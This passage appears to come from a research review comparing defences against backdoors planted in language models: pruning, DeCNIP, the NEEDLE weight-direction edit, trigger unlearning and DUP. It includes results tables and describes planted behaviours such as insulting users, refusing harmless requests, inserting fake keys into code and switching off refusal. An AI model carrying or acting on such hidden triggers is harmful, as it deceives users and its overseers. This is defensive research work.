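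Hughes and colleagues hypothesised that general abilities, learned from varied data, are spread over many redundant components, while narrow fine-tuning creates a backdoor in a small circuit. To test this, they compared five generic pruning strategies on every backdoored model, removing 10%, 50% or 90% of its parts. Two strategies removed whole heads or MLP layers. Two removed the smallest weights, either across the whole model or within each layer, and the last removed random weights.

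None of these strategies uses the trigger or compares activity with and without it. They test whether a backdoor survives widespread pruning, whereas DeCNIP tests whether a small, targeted change can disable it. A behaviour could survive the loss of half the heads and still depend on a few neurons that a targeted search would find. The hostile-tone results therefore cast doubt on the idea that backdoors in general are localised but don't refute DeCNIP's results.

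DeCNIP's tests also cover only backdoors that switch off refusal, the kind that generic pruning weakened fastest. Its search relies on the contrast between harmful and harmless requests, so it would need a different objective to find a trigger that changes the model's tone.

The increase at 90% is hard to interpret because the language model that rated the answers may have classified some garbled text from the heavily pruned models as strongly negative. Without the rates for prompts that lack the trigger, the increase also doesn't show that the trigger became more effective.

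### Editing a direction in the weights

Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running vector sum that later layers take as input. A behaviour such as a backdoor may correspond to a single direction in this vector space, even if it is spread over many neurons. *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) presents NEEDLE, a method that removes such a direction from the weights without pruning any neurons.

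The defender runs the model on prompts with and without the trigger and averages the activity at each layer while the model answers. The difference between the two averages, after removing the part that lies along the ordinary average, gives the backdoor direction b, which they scale to length 1. The simplest edit changes the weights so that a layer's output y becomes

y′ = y − (b · y) b

The layer can then no longer write anything along the backdoor direction b. Kim and colleagues tried this on a Gemma model with a backdoor that makes it insult the user. The attack success rate (ASR) fell to 5.5%, but the share of harmful requests the model answered rose by 14 percentage points. The backdoor direction overlapped with directions the model uses to refuse requests.

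NEEDLE therefore estimates four refusal directions from pairs of answers to harmful requests, one a refusal and the other not. If u is the part of b that is perpendicular to all four, the new edit is

y′ = y − (b · y) u / ‖u‖²

This still removes everything along b, but doesn't change the output along the refusal directions.

Suppose there is a single refusal direction, the first coordinate, and b is (0.6, 0.8). If a layer writes y = (3, 1), then b · y is 2.6. The simple edit gives (1.44, −1.08), which reduces the refusal signal from 3 to 1.44. For the new edit, u is (0, 0.8), and the result is (3, −2.25). Refusal stays at 3, and the component along b is 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × 2.25 = 0, but the layer's output moves by 3.25 instead of 2.6. The closer b lies to the refusal directions, the shorter u becomes and the larger the edit has to be.

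Kim and colleagues edit layers 12 to 34 in order. Since each edit changes what later layers receive, they recompute the activity after each layer and make a second, small correction to keep the refusal signal close to its original value. Most of the overlap with refusal lay outside the main refusal direction. In the insult example, harmful answers still rose by 11.6 points when only that direction was protected, compared with 5.8 points under the full method.

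### What NEEDLE removed and what it cost

The tests used Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B with three planted behaviours: insulting the user with a fixed sentence, refusing a harmless request, and inserting a fake secret key into code. Each behaviour had two triggers, and the table gives averages over the six backdoors. Capability loss is relative to the backdoored model, and a negative number means an improvement. The last column for each model shows the change in harmful answers in percentage points.

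| Defence | Gemma: ASR | Capability loss | Harmful answers | Qwen: ASR | Capability loss | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | – | – | 99.1% | – | – |
| NEEDLE | 1.7% | 0.5% | +4.0 | 5.0% | 0.7% | −3.7 |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 69.3% | −0.8% | +1.4 | 65.4% | −2.0% | −2.4 |
| Fine-tuning with the trigger | 29.4% | −0.7% | +6.0 | 29.6% | −1.9% | +3.4 |
| CROW | 5.0% | 14.8% | +19.8 | 63.3% | 4.5% | +3.6 |
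| BD-VAX | 37.6% | −1.6% | +6.5 | 27.8% | −3.9% | +1.4 |

CROW fine-tunes the model while keeping activity similar from one layer to the next. BD-VAX plants backdoors in copies of the model to find which components change, then suppresses those components and fine-tunes the model.

NEEDLE had the lowest average ASR on both models, and it changed the probabilities of ordinary answers much less than the other defences did. But its lead over fine-tuning with the trigger comes entirely from the code backdoors, where fine-tuning left an ASR of 84% to 92% and NEEDLE left 0%. On the other four backdoors, fine-tuning left an average of 0.3% on Gemma and 0.5% on Qwen, compared with NEEDLE's 2.5% and 7.5%.

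The comparison on code was also uneven. The code backdoors activate only when the prompt contains the trigger and asks for code. NEEDLE used coding prompts to find the backdoors' direction, while fine-tuning used data from a general collection of instructions. Fine-tuning on coding prompts with the trigger might have removed these backdoors too.

NEEDLE did worst on backdoors that cause refusals, where the behaviour to remove resembles the behaviour to protect. On Qwen, these backdoors still worked on 11.5% and 15.5% of prompts after NEEDLE. Fine-tuning with the trigger reduced this to 0.5%, but raised the rate of harmful answers by 17 to 19 percentage points, compared with 2 to 3 for NEEDLE.

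Harmful answers on Qwen fell overall only because of one insult backdoor, for which they dropped by 28.5 points. Over the other five backdoors, they rose by about 1 point on average.

Kim and colleagues conclude that a single direction can largely capture a backdoor. But their insult backdoor always produces the same sentence, so it may be simpler than the hostile tone that Hughes and colleagues planted, which appears in differently worded answers. Kim and colleagues also did not test backdoors that switch off refusal, the only kind DeCNIP was tested on, so the two sets of results can't show which method works better.

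### Unlearning one trigger to suppress others

With NEEDLE, the defender still has to find the trigger. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, suggest a way to avoid this. They found that training a model to ignore one trigger can also suppress backdoors that use other triggers. They observed this in three model families, with backdoors planted during pretraining or continued pretraining.

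The effect depends on which backdoor the defender removes. To find out why, Bouger and colleagues introduced a measure called Cross Activation Shift Distance, which compares how different training runs change a model.

They propose that defenders plant a backdoor of their own and then remove it, in the hope of also removing an attacker's backdoor. Wu and Wang had also suggested planting a known backdoor, but only in a separate network, to choose ANP's settings. A defender could confirm that their own trigger no longer works, but this would not show whether an attacker's unknown trigger still does.

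The defence in *DUP*, by Hu, Ding and colleagues, starts only when an attacker uses the trigger. A detector flags inputs that produce unusual activity inside the model. The defender then trains small added matrices to move the model's predictions on flagged inputs away from the original model's, while keeping its predictions on clean examples correct. On average, the detector missed 6.3% of triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 5.9% of clean ones. Hu and colleagues tested DUP on two generative models with three billion weights each, but only on classification tasks. They report that it also withstands some attackers who adapt to it.

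### How much each method needs to know

The methods need different amounts of information about the trigger:

| Method | What it changes | What the defender must know about the trigger | Other information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning of attention heads | Whole heads, then all weights through fine-tuning | Nothing | Clean labelled data |
| DeCNIP | About 0.1% of MLP neurons | Its success rate, to set the search threshold as in the experiments | The unwanted behaviour, with harmful and harmless requests |
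| NEEDLE | One direction in the output weights of layers 12 to 34 | The trigger and where it goes in the prompt | Examples of refusals and of compliance |
| Unlearning another trigger | Weights, through further training | Nothing about the attacker's trigger | A known trigger, possibly one the defender has planted |
| DUP | Small added matrices | Nothing in advance, but inputs with the trigger have to arrive | Clean labelled data |

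NEEDLE could in principle use the strings that DeCNIP finds. But if those strings are jailbreaks, the direction they reveal may relate more to refusal than to the backdoor, and NEEDLE is designed to leave refusal unchanged.

Neither Li and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues tested whether their repaired models relearn the backdoor, though Kim and colleagues name this as future work. The backdoor may be especially easy to restore in DeCNIP's models, because the damped weights keep their original pattern at a tenth of its strength and further training would only have to amplify it.
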